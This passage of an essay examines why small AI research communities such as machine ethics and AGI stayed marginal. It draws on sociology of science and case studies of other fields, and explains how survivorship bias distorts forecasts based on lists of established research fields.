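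One possible intellectual link is the philosopher Douglas Walton, who was on ExaCt's committee in 2012 and co-wrote a paper for that year's workshop. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review for DARPA's programme, covers his view that explanation is a dialogue aimed at shared understanding. But the review cites work he published from 2004 onwards, so his inclusion may have had nothing to do with ExaCt. It also traces explanation systems back to the expert systems of the 1970s, a source both communities shared.

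This case therefore counts as absorbed into mainstream AI research. Opaque machine-learning models gave researchers there their own reason to care about explanation, and DARPA funded a large programme. The IJCAI-ECAI Workshop on XAI is still running in 2026, and none of its five named organisers appears in the 2005 call.

### Eldercare, assistants and the overlap between groups

AAAI's *Caring Machines* (2005) described the need behind the eldercare symposium. The number of older Americans was growing while the number of carers was shrinking, and older people strongly wanted to stay in their own homes. Many projects had already tried to help, but most dealt with only a narrow part of the care that someone living alone needs.

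Three years later, Marjorie Skubic organised a second symposium, subtitled "New Solutions to Old Problems". dblp's *AAAI Fall Symposium 2008* lists a paper there by Michael and Susan Anderson on EthEl, their medication reminder. A blog post, *Machine Ethics Panel at the AAAI 2008 Fall Symposium* (2008), describes a panel there on machine ethics. The panel called for an ethical dimension in care technology and showed a video of a simple mobile robot to argue that even apparently harmless systems need one. Machine ethicists thus found an audience at another group's meeting, which a search for meetings with "ethics" in the title would miss.

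It is unclear what became of the eldercare work, and a search for later meetings with "eldercare" in the title wouldn't settle the question. The 2008 participants worked on sensors, machine learning and assistive robots. Each of these fields has its own conferences, where researchers could have continued the same work without using the name.

Mixed-initiative assistants can't safely be coded as absorbed or not absorbed without the later history of the symposium's topic. Digital assistants are now everywhere, and Gunning's biographical note credits PAL, a DARPA project he managed, with producing Apple's assistant Siri. But PAL began in 2003, before the symposium, and an assistant that waits for a command isn't an example of mixed initiative, in which the software can also take the lead. A coder who looked for the symposium's actual question, rather than just the word "assistant", might therefore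 not record a success.

This group also overlapped with explanation-aware computing. The 2005 ExaCt call listed the role of explanation in mixed-initiative interaction among its topics. Both chairs of the assistants symposium, Aha and Gheorghe Tecuci, were on ExaCt's committee in 2012. That year's call, listed in PhilEvents' *Explanation-aware computing (ExaCt 2012)* (2012), again linked explanation to mixed-initiative problem solving. A change in fashion can help or hurt both groups when they share people and a question, so the eight symposia aren't independent trials.

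### Two communities chosen by hand

Biologically inspired cognitive architectures (BICA) and machine consciousness also had venues early. They appear here because they are already known as small communities that lasted, so they are not part of the cohort and should not be counted in any success rate.

BICA researchers design AI systems on the model of human and animal minds. They met at the AAAI fall symposia in 2008 (Beal, Bello et al., 2009) and again in 2009, when BICA was one of seven symposia (*AI Magazine*, 2010). Its annual conference began in 2010 and its journal in 2012. The community's closest ties are with other small groups. Alexei Samsonovich, one of its main organisers, has also presented work at the AGI conferences since 2008.

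Machine consciousness researchers ask whether a machine could be conscious and try to model consciousness in software. They held an AAAI fall symposium in 2007, and the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* ran from 2009 to 2014. The journal then seemed defunct until its publisher revived it in 2020 as the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness*.

### What eight symposia can support

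Six of the eight cases are unresolved, so anywhere from none to six could have led to an established field, and a success rate can't yet be calculated. Even with all eight resolved, the sample would be small. If 31 percent of first symposia lead to established fields in the long run, the chance that all eight would fail is 0.69⁸, or about 5 percent. Eight failures would therefore be only moderate evidence against a success rate as high as 31 percent, and weaker evidence if the groups' outcomes were linked.

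The choice of one series in one year also matters. *AI Magazine* lists educational data mining among the workshops AAAI held alongside its main conference in July 2005, and the subject has had its own annual international conference since 2008. According to AAAI, the fall 1995 series included a symposium on genetic programming, a method that evolves computer programs, and an annual conference on it began the next year. Both cases come to mind because they did well, so neither can be added to the cohort without every other workshop or symposium in its series, including the forgotten ones.

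Even a complete list of meetings requires some judgement. The *AI Magazine* report gives the number of July 2005 workshops as fourteen in one place and thirteen in another. The organisers cancelled one of the eight symposia in AAAI's 2006 fall series, so a researcher building a larger cohort would have to decide in advance whether a cancelled meeting counts as a start.

The topics of the symposia also differed in age. AAAI had hosted a workshop on automated care in 2002, and research on explanation in AI went back decades. Some organisers may never have meant to found a field. The symposium on anticipation had the same title as a European research project, MindRACES, which listed it among its events in *AAAI 2005 Fall Symposium on Anticipatory Cognitive Embodied Systems* (2005). A project can publish its results and disband without having failed. Coding such a symposium as "ended" would be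 accurate but would be little help in estimating how often attempts to found a field succeed.

Poor records make it hard to confirm that a research community has ended. A group that has stopped meeting often has nobody to maintain its website or announce that it is over. The 2012 ExaCt proceedings referred readers to a Yahoo discussion group for news of future workshops, and Yahoo shut down its groups service in 2020.

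### How long venues last

General data on how long workshops last would help fill these gaps, but published figures are hard to find. Compiling them would be a large task, as *Development of Computer Science Disciplines* (2011) reports 2,716 conference series and 774 journals in the dblp bibliography as of 2010. That count doesn't show whether most of the series were still running, because the bibliography keeps records of those that stopped.

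*Analysis of Computer Science Communities Based on DBLP* (2010) found that only about 2 percent of authors at top-ranked conferences kept publishing there for more than ten years, and about 1.4 percent of all authors in the bibliography had careers that long. It suggests this is likely because most authors are doctoral students who later leave research. The percentages probably underestimate how many people stay, because anyone who first published in 2005 could not have reached ten years by 2010. Still, if most authors leave early, a venue has to keep recruiting new authors to survive, and a small one can depend heavily on the few who stay.

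Someone could estimate a workshop's lifespan from its proceedings. The *Semantic Publishing Challenge* (2015), a competition to extract information from scientific publications, asked entrants to identify "workshops that have died" among those on CEUR-WS, a free online publisher of proceedings. A workshop counted as dead if it did not publish there the following year. This rule is easy to automate, but it would also count a workshop as dead if it changed publisher or took a year off. A one-year rule applied to meetings in general would have counted ExaCt as dead in 2006, although six more workshops followed.

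## Why some communities stay marginal

Machine ethicists and AGI researchers kept meeting for about twenty years without gaining much standing. Sociologists and grant-makers have proposed several causes for this kind of stagnation, from premature publicity to hostility from neighbouring fields. Most of their evidence comes from fields outside AI, and it shows correlations more clearly than causes.

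### What an intellectual movement needs

The sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross treat a new school of thought as something like a social movement. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, define such a movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scholars. They make four claims about it:

- It is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars are unhappy with the main direction of their field.
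- It is more likely to succeed when its members can get key resources, such as jobs, research money and prestige.
- It is more likely to succeed when its members have sustained contact with possible recruits, for example in university departments and laboratories.
- Its success depends on whether members present their ideas in a way that fits the concerns of people already in the field.

The AGI community fits the claim about emergence well. Its founders complained that AI had abandoned its original goal, and a few of them, such as John Laird, already had high standing. The community did worse on the other three conditions. A conference lasts only a few days a year, too little time to train researchers the way a laboratory trains its doctoral students over several years. The name "AGI" also implied that mainstream researchers were working on the wrong problem, which was unlikely to win many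 of them over.

Machine ethicists disagreed less with the mainstream. They raised a subject that few AI researchers had discussed, at a time when hardly any AI system made decisions that looked like moral ones. Value alignment researchers later had an easier task because they could describe their subject as a fault in the rewards their colleagues already used.

*Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), a commentary, objects that the theory's four claims mostly list favourable conditions and give little detail on how these produce success. The claim about presentation is also hard to test if the only sign that a message appealed to people is that the movement grew. Frickel and Gross did include failed movements among their examples, which many historians of science don't. But in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, a 2014 interview with Muehlhauser, Frickel acknowledged that case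 studies alone cannot produce general knowledge, and he hoped for more comparative work.

### Early publicity and quarrels with neighbours

Muehlhauser made a small comparison of this kind in his 2017 review of field-building, which looked at two fields that had grown unusually slowly, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. Cryonics is the preservation of people at low temperature when medicine can no longer save them, in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Companies had preserved only about 250 people since the 1960s. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed technology in which tiny machines called assemblers would build objects by bonding atoms together precisely. Eric Drexler and a few others had promoted it since the mid-1980s.

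Muehlhauser found that advocates of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology had courted a popular audience before doing much technical work, and had disparaged the sciences closest to their own. Cryobiologists and chemists resented the attention given to claims with so little evidence, and some wrongly believed that the publicity had brought in a lot of money. The advocates had therefore alienated the scientists best placed to join them or recommend them to funders. When the US government began to support nanotechnology on a large scale, it largely excluded Drexler and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

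Muehlhauser calls these findings rough impressions and says he is "very uncertain" that either habit had much effect. He acknowledges that doubts about whether the technologies can work at all may fully explain the slow growth.

Publicity explains at most part of why the AGI conferences stayed marginal. Goertzel was also chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, which made the humanoid robot Sophia, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ben Goertzel* (2020). Sophia's television appearances irritated some mainstream AI researchers, but the robot first appeared in 2016, when submissions to the conferences had already been falling for several years. The explanation fits machine ethics even less well, because the Andersons had built working programs before they wrote for *Scientific American*.

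The AGI community had a slightly dismissive name for its neighbours' work. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 3*, Goertzel calls current systems "Narrow AI". This is mild compared with what some successful scholars have said about their neighbours. Douglas Baird, later dean of the University of Chicago Law School, recalled that pioneers of the economic analysis of law would study family law for six weeks and then publish articles explaining why everything in it was wrong. The specialists, he joked, replied that they were only 80 percent wrong. Law and economics was nevertheless entering the legal mainstream by the 1980s. A new field can apparently survive even if its scholars insult an old one, provided that people in the old field need its results.

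Cultured meat is a similar counterexample to the idea that publicity keeps a field marginal. Mark Post presented a laboratory-grown hamburger at a televised tasting in 2013, and Snodin and Kinniment judge that the field was self-sustaining by that year. Unlike the advocates of assemblers, however, Post had something to show.

### Boundary work

Critics can also push a group away deliberately. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, used the term boundary work for scientists' habit of describing science in a way that excludes a particular rival. They may do this to take over another profession's field, to keep jobs and authority from competitors, or to avoid blame for how others use their discoveries. Gieryn expected the same tactics between specialties within science. Critics are most likely to treat a marginal community as a competitor and call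 its work amateur or pseudoscientific.

Scientists can describe science differently depending on which rival they are comparing it with. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall stressed observation and practical usefulness when he contrasted science with religion, but theory and knowledge for its own sake when he contrasted it with engineering. Gieryn does not accuse him of bad faith, since science has all these qualities. Still, the example suggests that it is useful to check whether any group of critics applies the same standard to its own work.

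Gieryn's account of phrenology shows how hard it is to separate exclusion from fair criticism. Phrenologists claimed to judge character from bumps on the skull. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists argued that these claims were too vague to test and that only trained specialists could assess them. George Combe, the leading local phrenologist, told audiences to observe nature and decide for themselves. He failed to get the university's chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section.

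Combe had also met contrary evidence. He held that the cerebellum, a part at the back of the brain, controlled sexual activity and was larger in men. The philosopher William Hamilton ran experiments that apparently showed the opposite. Combe kept the claim and answered that phrenology was an "estimative" science rather than an exact one. Later psychologists took up some ideas of Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, without accepting the phrenologists as colleagues, which is an example of absorption from a century and a half before the AI cases.

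Cryonicists describe much harsher treatment. According to one of them, whose account Muehlhauser summarises, cryobiologists repeatedly called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. The cryobiologists' professional societies changed their bylaws to keep out new members with links to cryonics. Cryobiologists also threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so the cryonicists had to build their own. Muehlhauser notes that this source may be biased.

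Nothing comparable is known to have happened to either AI community. AAAI hosted the machine ethics symposium and cooperated with the first AGI conferences. Goertzel believes that some researchers hid their AGI ambitions for fear of ridicule, and he may be right. Both communities also did some boundary work, when the symposium's organisers rejected Hibbard's paper and when Goertzel suggested that every serious researcher shared his view of language models. Neglect explains the communities' position better than exclusion does, because mainstream researchers had little reason to expel people whose papers they could ignore.

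### Prototypes, critics and 29 factors

For each of ten technology fields, Snodin and Kinniment recorded which of 29 factors were present in each year, including a prestigious advocate, commercial products and government interest. Eight of the fields had become established. The two exceptions were atomically precise manufacturing, essentially Drexler's programme under a newer name, and Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS), a programme to repair the bodily damage that comes with age.

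All eight established fields had an early prototype and faced no scientific pushback when they became established. Neither was true of the two exceptions in 2020. An early prototype meant a physical device that performed at least some aspect of the intended technology's function. No scientific pushback meant that researchers reported neither prestigious critics nor general opposition from the scientific establishment.

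Snodin thinks it unlikely that both factors would separate the groups this way by chance, and a rough calculation partly supports him. A factor separates the groups perfectly only if all eight established fields have it and the two unestablished ones don't. There are 45 ways to pick two fields from ten, so a factor that exactly eight fields have would separate the groups by chance with probability 1/45. If ten of the 29 factors were each present in exactly eight fields, and the factors were independent, two or more would separate the groups by chance about 2 percent of the time. If all 29 were, the figure would be 14 percent.

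But these two factors are probably not independent, since scientists often object to a proposal because nobody has built any part of it. If both reflect one problem, the relevant figure is the chance that at least one factor separates the groups, which is 20 percent with ten candidates and 48 percent with 29. Snodin and Kinniment may also have picked exceptions that were especially ambitious and controversial, which adds further doubt. Muehlhauser's comparison is not independent support, because both studies include Drexler's programme.

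The result on money is more surprising, because risk-tolerant funding was clearly not enough to establish a field. Snodin and Kinniment count a field as having such funding if it receives more than $1 million a year, in 1990 dollars, from sources that accept a real chance of failure. All eight established fields had this funding beforehand, so it may be necessary, but both exceptions had also had it for a decade or more. Machine ethics may have come close to that threshold, since the US Navy's grant alone was worth about $0.8 million a year in 1990 dollars.

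Most of the established fields had no prestigious advocate when they became established, and most had no place in the popular imagination, so neither advantage was necessary. This doesn't contradict Frickel and Gross, whose claim about high-status scholars concerns how a movement begins, but it suggests that a famous supporter is a poor substitute for results. Fields with fewer than about 13 of the 29 factors were very unlikely to be established, and those with 19 or more were very likely to be. Snodin takes this as a tentative sign that many kinds of help matter and that no single one is decisive.

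The prototype test is hard to apply to AI. Programs such as MedEthEx and NARS perform part of their intended function, so their communities arguably had prototypes, but those communities still lacked a shared way to measure progress.

Even without an agreed score, a field can attract outsiders if its demonstrations are striking enough. Ned Seeman spent about twenty years building DNA structures that were impressive but not practically useful. By the early 2000s the techniques were good enough to make tiny DNA "walkers" and folded shapes, and many new groups joined. A theorem similarly drew outsiders to quantum computing. The theorems about AIXI did not attract them, probably because they solved no problem that outsiders already had.

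### A few organisers and a few funders

Seeman's long solitary effort also suggests that dependence on a few people does not always keep a field marginal. Such dependence can hold a field back because, if one person raises the money and invites the speakers, the field relies on that person's contacts, interests and reputation. The AGI conferences fit this pattern. Muehlhauser thought that AGI research became more cohesive and active after Goertzel "and a few others" began to promote it. Machine ethics fits less well, since it has had several funders and people in many countries have continued the work.

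Most fields begin with a few people. Law and economics owed much of its early success to one legal scholar, Henry Manne. He organised economics courses for law professors and judges, and by 1990 about 40 percent of US federal judges had attended one of his seminars. He also ran fellowships that helped economists take law degrees, and 16 of the 33 fellows went on to academic posts. Conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million to build up the subject between 1985 and 1989, much of it for programmes at elite law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had law and economics programmes, other schools were under pressure to follow.

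The $16,000 in sponsorship for the 2009 AGI conference paid for a meeting, not a research programme, so the difference in scale partly reflects a difference in purpose. How the money was used matters more than the amount. Manne put people into permanent jobs at institutions run by others, where they could train students and sit on hiring committees, while the AGI organisers mainly gave existing researchers a place to meet. Continued dependence on founders may also result from low standing, because ambitious newcomers have little reason to take over a conference that will not help their careers.

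### Unfashionable methods

Both communities relied heavily on methods that mainstream AI was leaving, such as logic and cognitive architectures. After 2012, students, reviewers and employers turned to deep learning. Papers on other methods then had fewer qualified reviewers and potential readers, and their authors had fewer places to apply for jobs. Even Goertzel later included neural networks in his approach. *Never work with children or animals … or humans*, an account of his views, lists them as one of three approaches he was trying to combine.

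The timing fits the AGI conferences, whose submissions fell from 2011 to 2019, better than it fits machine ethics, which was already a small community before deep learning took over. Being marginal may also partly explain a community's unfashionable methods, because a researcher whose favourite method is losing ground has more reason to join a small community that welcomes it. Such communities would then collect unfashionable methods even if the methods did them no harm. The AGI series was also open to every approach, yet few deep learning researchers submitted papers during the 2010s, so something besides method must have kept them away.

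### A venue of one's own

One possible reason is that they already had better places to publish. A separate venue can also isolate members of a small community. An author who needs a publication can submit to a friendly programme committee instead of spending another year trying to persuade a sceptical one. The author then never hears the objections that would have improved the paper, and outsiders never see it. Combe did something similar when he asked the public, rather than anatomists, to judge phrenology.

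No study seems to have measured this effect in AI. A researcher could look for it among people who published both before and after their community founded a conference, by checking whether they sent fewer papers to mainstream venues afterwards. The study would need a comparison group of similar researchers without such a conference, because publishing habits also change with age and seniority.

A separate venue is probably not harmful in itself. Snodin and Kinniment found that conferences, talks and research programmes that created a community were often milestones, as in AI, fusion power and quantum computing. Machine ethics is also marginal, even though it never had an annual conference.

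How a group uses its venue probably matters more. In the early 1980s, conservative American law students who felt alienated from their mostly liberal schools founded the Federalist Society. Its frequent debates made members more familiar with conservative legal ideas and more confident in arguing for them, and helped reduce the stigma those ideas carried at the law schools. The AGI community invited prominent outsiders to give keynotes, but a keynote speaker doesn't have to attack the host's papers or defend a position against them.

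### Was the mainstream right?

A simpler explanation is that the ideas did not work and other scientists noticed. Nobody has revived a cryopreserved person or built one of Drexler's assemblers. No computer can run AIXI, and none of the early AGI architectures came close to general intelligence. MedEthEx handled only one kind of dilemma. Given the evidence available in 2008, a professor had good reason to advise a student to work on something else.

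Infeasibility also accounts for most of the other proposed causes. Advocates without results have little to offer except publicity. Scientists criticise undemonstrated claims, and funders stay away. A method goes out of fashion when it stops producing progress, and authors start their own venues when reviewers elsewhere reject their papers. If infeasibility were the only real cause, Muehlhauser would still have found hostility from neighbouring fields, and Snodin and Kinniment would still have found scientific pushback and a lack of prototypes.

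Frickel and Gross's theory can't settle the matter, because it sets aside the quality of ideas. According to *R5* (2023), a set of reading notes on their article, the theory assumes that scholars come to accept an idea as true through social processes, not because it is true. Frickel was less stark in 2014, saying that new ideas are necessary but insufficient. His main example was the organised denial of climate change, which he thought had blocked policy in the US. But the deniers gained very little standing among climate scientists, despite their money and organisation. This suggests that evidence counts for more inside a science than in politics.

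Several kinds of evidence could help separate a correct judgement from unfair exclusion. An experimenter could test for stigma directly by sending reviewers the same paper under two titles, one with the words "artificial general intelligence" and one without. With 200 reviewers in each group, acceptance rates of 15 and 25 percent would differ by about two and a half standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. The experiment would measure today's attitudes, though, which have probably changed a great deal since 2008.

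Historians can also ask how critics reacted when a field fixed its faults. Research on RNA vaccines nearly ended in the 1990s because delivering the molecule had deadly side effects in animals. Gene therapies based on DNA looked more promising. Interest returned after Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman published a way around the problem in 2005. The critics had correctly identified the fault but misjudged the field's prospects. A good result changed their minds, so they do not seem to have been defending a boundary.

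Absorption, in which outsiders take up a community's question, provides a third kind of evidence, and the most useful one for the two AI communities. Outsiders with more money and no loyalty to the founders are free to adopt the community's methods too. The large AI laboratories and the alignment researchers mostly did not adopt them. Some may never have read the earlier work, but if those methods had been much better than the alternatives, someone with a large budget would probably have noticed by now.

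The mainstream therefore seems to have been largely right about the methods. Its lack of interest in the questions, which many of the same researchers now consider urgent, is harder to defend. They could argue that the questions were premature in 2005, since nobody had a system capable enough to study. That is a reasonable defence of working on other things, but a weaker defence of the view that the subject was not serious.

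### Whether deep learning changes the verdict

Members of marginal communities sometimes point to deep learning as proof that the mainstream can be badly wrong. Neural networks were unpopular in the 1990s and 2000s, when many machine-learning researchers preferred methods with firmer mathematical guarantees. The networks' success on ImageNet in 2012 made them popular.

This history shows that an unpopular method can have a great future. Like the doubters of RNA vaccines, critics of neural networks were partly right about what the method could do at the time but wrong about its future. Large networks needed more labelled data and faster chips than most researchers had in the 1990s, so the same idea performed much better in 2012 than it could have earlier.

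Deep learning researchers were never marginal in the way the AGI community was. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio held posts at well-known universities and published at NeurIPS, even when neural networks were unpopular. Banks used LeCun's networks to read cheques in the 1990s. Researchers tested neural networks and rival methods on the same tasks, so even sceptics could see how well the networks performed. Machine ethicists and AGI researchers had no such shared test to prove sceptics wrong.

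One famous recovery is also weak evidence of how often unpopular methods recover. To estimate that, someone would have to list the methods that were out of favour in, say, 2000 and find out what became of each. Neural networks are the only such method most people can name.

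## Survivorship bias in reference classes of research fields

Research fields such as neural networks are easy to remember because they succeeded. This is a problem for anyone who forecasts a new field's future using older fields as a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate how likely or how fast something similar will happen. If fields are included because they succeeded and failures are left out, the estimate suffers from survivorship bias.

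### An argument from established fields

The faulty forecast has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI, fusion power and quantum computing are now established fields.
2. Each held workshops or conferences early on.
3. Each took about N years from then to become established.
4. Therefore, a new field that has just held its first workshop will be established in about N years.

Survivorship bias is easier to miss when someone argues that, because quantum computing took about fifteen years to become established after its first conference, a new field that held its first workshop five years ago has about ten years to go.

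The conclusion can be false even if all the premises are true. Suppose that 100 new communities hold a first workshop and 10 of them become established. Another 300 groups interested in new topics never hold a workshop, and none becomes established. Every established community then had an early workshop, but a community that holds one has only a 10 percent chance of becoming established.

By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a group with a workshop succeeds equals the share of successful groups that had workshops (1), times the share of all groups that succeed (10/400), divided by the share of all groups that hold workshops (100/400). The result is 0.1. A list of the ten established fields shows only the share of successful groups that had workshops, not the other two numbers.

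Workshops could still matter a great deal in this example, and might even be necessary for success, since no group succeeded without one. But a group that held one would still have only a one in ten chance of succeeding.

The forecast overstates the probability of success, can understate how long success takes, and encourages people to mistake whatever successful fields have in common for the cause of their success.

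### Wald and the missing planes

The best-known illustration of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War. In the popular story, American commanders wanted to put armour where returning bombers had the most bullet holes. The statistician Abraham Wald told them to armour the places with the fewest, because planes hit there had not come back.

Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found very little evidence for the story's best details. Wald's memoranda are highly technical and contain no advice for the military. But W. Allen Wallis, who worked with Wald in the wartime research group, later wrote that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits on returning planes. He added that Wald had assumed, on good evidence, that hits in combat fell evenly across the plane.

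The memoranda, published as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980), include an example in which 380 of 400 planes return: 320 with no hits, 32 with one, 20 with two, 4 with three, 2 with four and 2 with five. Wald assumes that only enemy fire brings planes down and, in the simplest version, that every hit is equally dangerous.

Let *q* be the chance of surviving a hit. The 32 planes that returned with one hit are then the survivors of a larger group of 32/*q*, and the 20 with two hits are the survivors of 20/*q*². The calculation counts a lost plane by the number of hits it would have taken had it kept flying. All these groups together must make up the 80 planes that did not return unhit:

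32/*q* + 20/*q*² + 4/*q*³ + 2/*q*⁴ + 2/*q*⁵ = 80

The solution is *q* ≈ 0.85, so each hit had about a 15 percent chance of bringing the plane down.

Wald could work this out because he knew that 400 planes had set out. Someone who knew only about the 380 that returned would put 60 on the right-hand side instead of 80 and get *q* = 1, which would mean that hits were harmless. A list of established fields is like a list of returning planes, and usually nobody has counted the communities that started.

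### Truncation and the speed of success

We know by the end of the day whether a plane has returned, but a research community may become established decades after it starts. Even if no community ever fails, some may therefore look marginal only because they are young.

Suppose someone makes a list in 2024 of fields that have become established. A field that began in 2014 can be on the list only if it became established within ten years. Statisticians call this truncation, which means that cases beyond a limit are missing from the data. In censoring, a case is in the data but only a minimum waiting time is known. A 2014 field recorded as "not established after ten years" is a censored case, but if the compiler leaves it out, readers can't tell from the list that it exists.

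Suppose two fields begin every year. One becomes established after 10 years and the other after 30, so the true average is 20 years. The average on a list made at the end of 2024 depends on how far back the compiler looks.

| Fields begun since | Fast fields on the list | Slow fields on the list | Average time to establishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1924 | 91 | 71 | 18.8 years |
| 1984 | 31 | 11 | 15.2 years |
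| 2000 | 15 | 0 | 10 years |

Preferring recent cases because they seem more relevant to a new field therefore makes the error worse. Someone compiling a reference class only from fields begun by 1994 would get the right average, because even the slow ones would have had time to finish. In practice, though, nobody knows in advance how long the wait can be. Cultured meat, for example, took more than sixty years by Snodin and Kinniment's estimate.

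Snodin and Kinniment count from the year someone first deliberately explored the technology, which can be long before anyone holds a workshop, so their waiting times can't simply be added to the date of a new field's first workshop.

### What successful fields have in common

Political scientists have faced the same problem. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) criticised their habit of choosing cases by outcome, such as studying only revolutions to explain revolution. A researcher who finds that two fast-growing countries share a trait still needs to check whether slow-growing countries lack it.

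Geddes's main example was economic growth. Scholars had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which all grew fast and kept tight control over workers and unions. Many concluded that controlling labour helped an economy to grow. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. The pattern that had made the theory attractive did not appear in this larger sample. Repression accounted for only 7 percent of the variation in growth, and the relationship was slightly negative. Geddes didn't claim to have refuted the theory, since she had not controlled for other differences between countries.

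Researchers can make this mistake without deliberately choosing successes. When Geddes looked only at East Asia, repression seemed to account for 56 percent of the variation in growth. Incomes there had grown by 5.2 percent a year on average, compared with 2.2 percent in Latin America and 1.0 percent in Africa, so choosing the region was almost the same as selecting for fast growth. Similarly, someone who picks research fields that have textbooks or good published histories will mostly pick successes.

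A better method is to start from the supposed cause and see what followed. The sociologist Theda Skocpol argued, mainly from the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions, that foreign military threats lead to revolution where the social structure allows it. Geddes tested this by taking Latin American countries that seemed to have the right structure and looking for defeats in war that had led to invasion or loss of territory. She found eight, and only one, Bolivia's in 1935, was followed by a revolution within twenty years. The equivalent for research fields is to list first workshops and trace what became of each, as with the eight AAAI symposia of 2005.

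A study's end date can also mislead. Geddes describes an essay in which the economist Albert Hirschman suggested that countries would bring inflation under control as competing groups learned that nobody gained from it. His study of Chile stopped in 1961, after inflation had fallen from 33 percent in 1959 to 5 percent and then risen to 10. Later figures showed no such learning. Similarly, a history of submissions to the AGI conferences would explain a decline if it ended in 2019 and a revival if it ended in 2025.

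### Workshops, risk and persistence

Jerker Denrell, who studies organisations, applied a similar argument to business in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). The companies that managers can observe have survived a process that removed many others. Denrell tells his students that all successful executives brush their teeth, but nobody thinks this is why they succeeded (Krakovsky 2004).

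Early workshops are common because almost any group of researchers with a shared interest will meet. Snodin points out that a few of the 29 factors in his study are present in established fields almost by definition. One is a network of at least about five researchers in fairly regular contact. Workshops are an ordinary way to keep such a network together, so it would not be surprising to find them in the history of every established field even if they had no effect on success.

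Denrell also points out that a risky practice can look good among survivors even if it makes no difference on average. Suppose 100 research communities each commit to only one method. Ten grow to 1,000 members and 90 collapse. Another 100 communities stay open to many methods, and each ends up with 100 members. Both groups average 100 members if the collapsed communities count as zero. But among the survivors, the communities that chose one method are ten times as large as the others.

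The AGI conferences chose to stay neutral between methods. Comparing them with famous fields that grew around a single technique is a poor way to judge that choice, because the comparison leaves out single-technique communities that collapsed and were forgotten. Leaving them out could make neutrality look worse than it was, though this doesn't show that neutrality was wise.

Persistence raises the same difficulty. According to Krakovsky, Denrell had his idea at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker praised their refusal to give up and their ability to win support from sceptics, and Denrell thought that these traits were also necessary "in order to fail spectacularly". Ned Seeman and Eric Drexler both persisted, but only Seeman's field, DNA nanotechnology, has become established. Denrell observes that people tend to call a decision visionary if it turns out well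 and reckless if it doesn't, so even a history that includes failures may describe the same behaviour in two ways.

Bioethics shows how much a contrasting case can add. Historians have often explained its rise by new medical technology and research scandals. But Robert Baker, a historian whom Muehlhauser quotes, argues that none of the factors usually cited was unique to America. New treatments were just as disruptive in Europe, where medical societies kept their authority over medical ethics and bioethicists had much less influence. The American Medical Association had left ethical questions to each doctor's judgement for most of the twentieth century, which gave outsiders room to become the experts. Someone who studied only the United States could easily have attributed the rise of bioethics entirely to technology.

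### How two studies chose their fields

Muehlhauser took potential cases from earlier research on the history of philanthropy, an almanac of American philanthropy, suggestions from colleagues and his own knowledge. One of his main starting points was a collection of cases linked from the article "Philanthropy's Success Stories". He then selected cases based on whether good histories were available and how closely the field resembled research on the risks of advanced AI as it was in mid-2016.

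Neither criterion requires a field to have succeeded, and the study includes cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, so it isn't limited to successes. Still, people who write about philanthropy have more reason to record a grant that helped create a field than one that produced two workshops and a report. Muehlhauser's study is therefore good evidence that the usual methods of building a field can work, but weak evidence of how often they do. He is cautious even about bioethics, the clearest success, writing that its early funders did most of the obvious things and "got lucky" in how large an effect they had.

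Snodin and Kinniment wanted fields with a clear technological goal and a substantial academic side. They favoured recent fields, and large ones partly because data on these were easier to collect. They struggled to identify fields that had made some progress and then stalled, and to find data on them. Snodin thinks their two unestablished examples, atomically precise manufacturing and the SENS programme against ageing, probably reflect the authors' contact with futurists and related communities.

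Eight of their ten fields became established, but 80 percent is not an estimate of the success rate, and they don't present it as one. In the invented population of 100 communities, a researcher who finds eight of the 10 successes and two of the 90 failures will have a sample that is 80 percent successful, although the true rate is 10 percent. For that to happen, each success would have to be 36 times as easy to find as each failure, which is a large ratio but not an absurd one when the successes have textbooks and many of the failures left only a web page.

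*Selective Sampling of Empirical Settings in Organizational Studies* (Denrell and Kovacs, 2008) notes that studies of organisations typically focus on large populations and widespread practices because more data are available about them. The paper uses a simulation to examine how this affects the results.

Poor records can also distort a comparison even when it includes failures. Snodin and Kinniment often recorded a factor as absent when they found no evidence that it was present. Snodin expects well-documented fields, such as fusion power, to show more factors for this reason alone. A forgotten community may have had a prototype or a wealthy supporter that no history mentions, and it would then seem to have failed for lack of something it had.

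The same person recorded a field's factors and chose the year it became established, which could have introduced a further bias. That person might naturally pick a year when several factors appeared at once. Snodin found that the number of factors predicted establishment in the same year unusually well, which made him a little suspicious. The pattern may be real, since a breakthrough such as Shor's algorithm can change several things together, but he avoided results that depended heavily on the exact year.

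The waiting times for these 10 technology fields may be too short or too long for a typical field. The preference for recent fields tends to exclude slow successes, which makes the times shorter. Snodin says the preference for large technologies may make them longer, because ambitious projects could take longer than most. He warns readers not to treat the times as forecasts for a typical field, and suggests starting from the phrase "for these 10 technology fields, our data shows".

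### If the field succeeds

A defender of success-only lists can reply that they were meant to show how long a field takes to become established, if it ever does, rather than its chance of success. This use is legitimate if the list is not truncated. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, observes that disputes about the subject are sometimes held up by misunderstandings about the dependent variable, the outcome a study tries to explain. A list chosen by success is badly suited to explaining success but may be suitable for comparing fast successes with slow ones.

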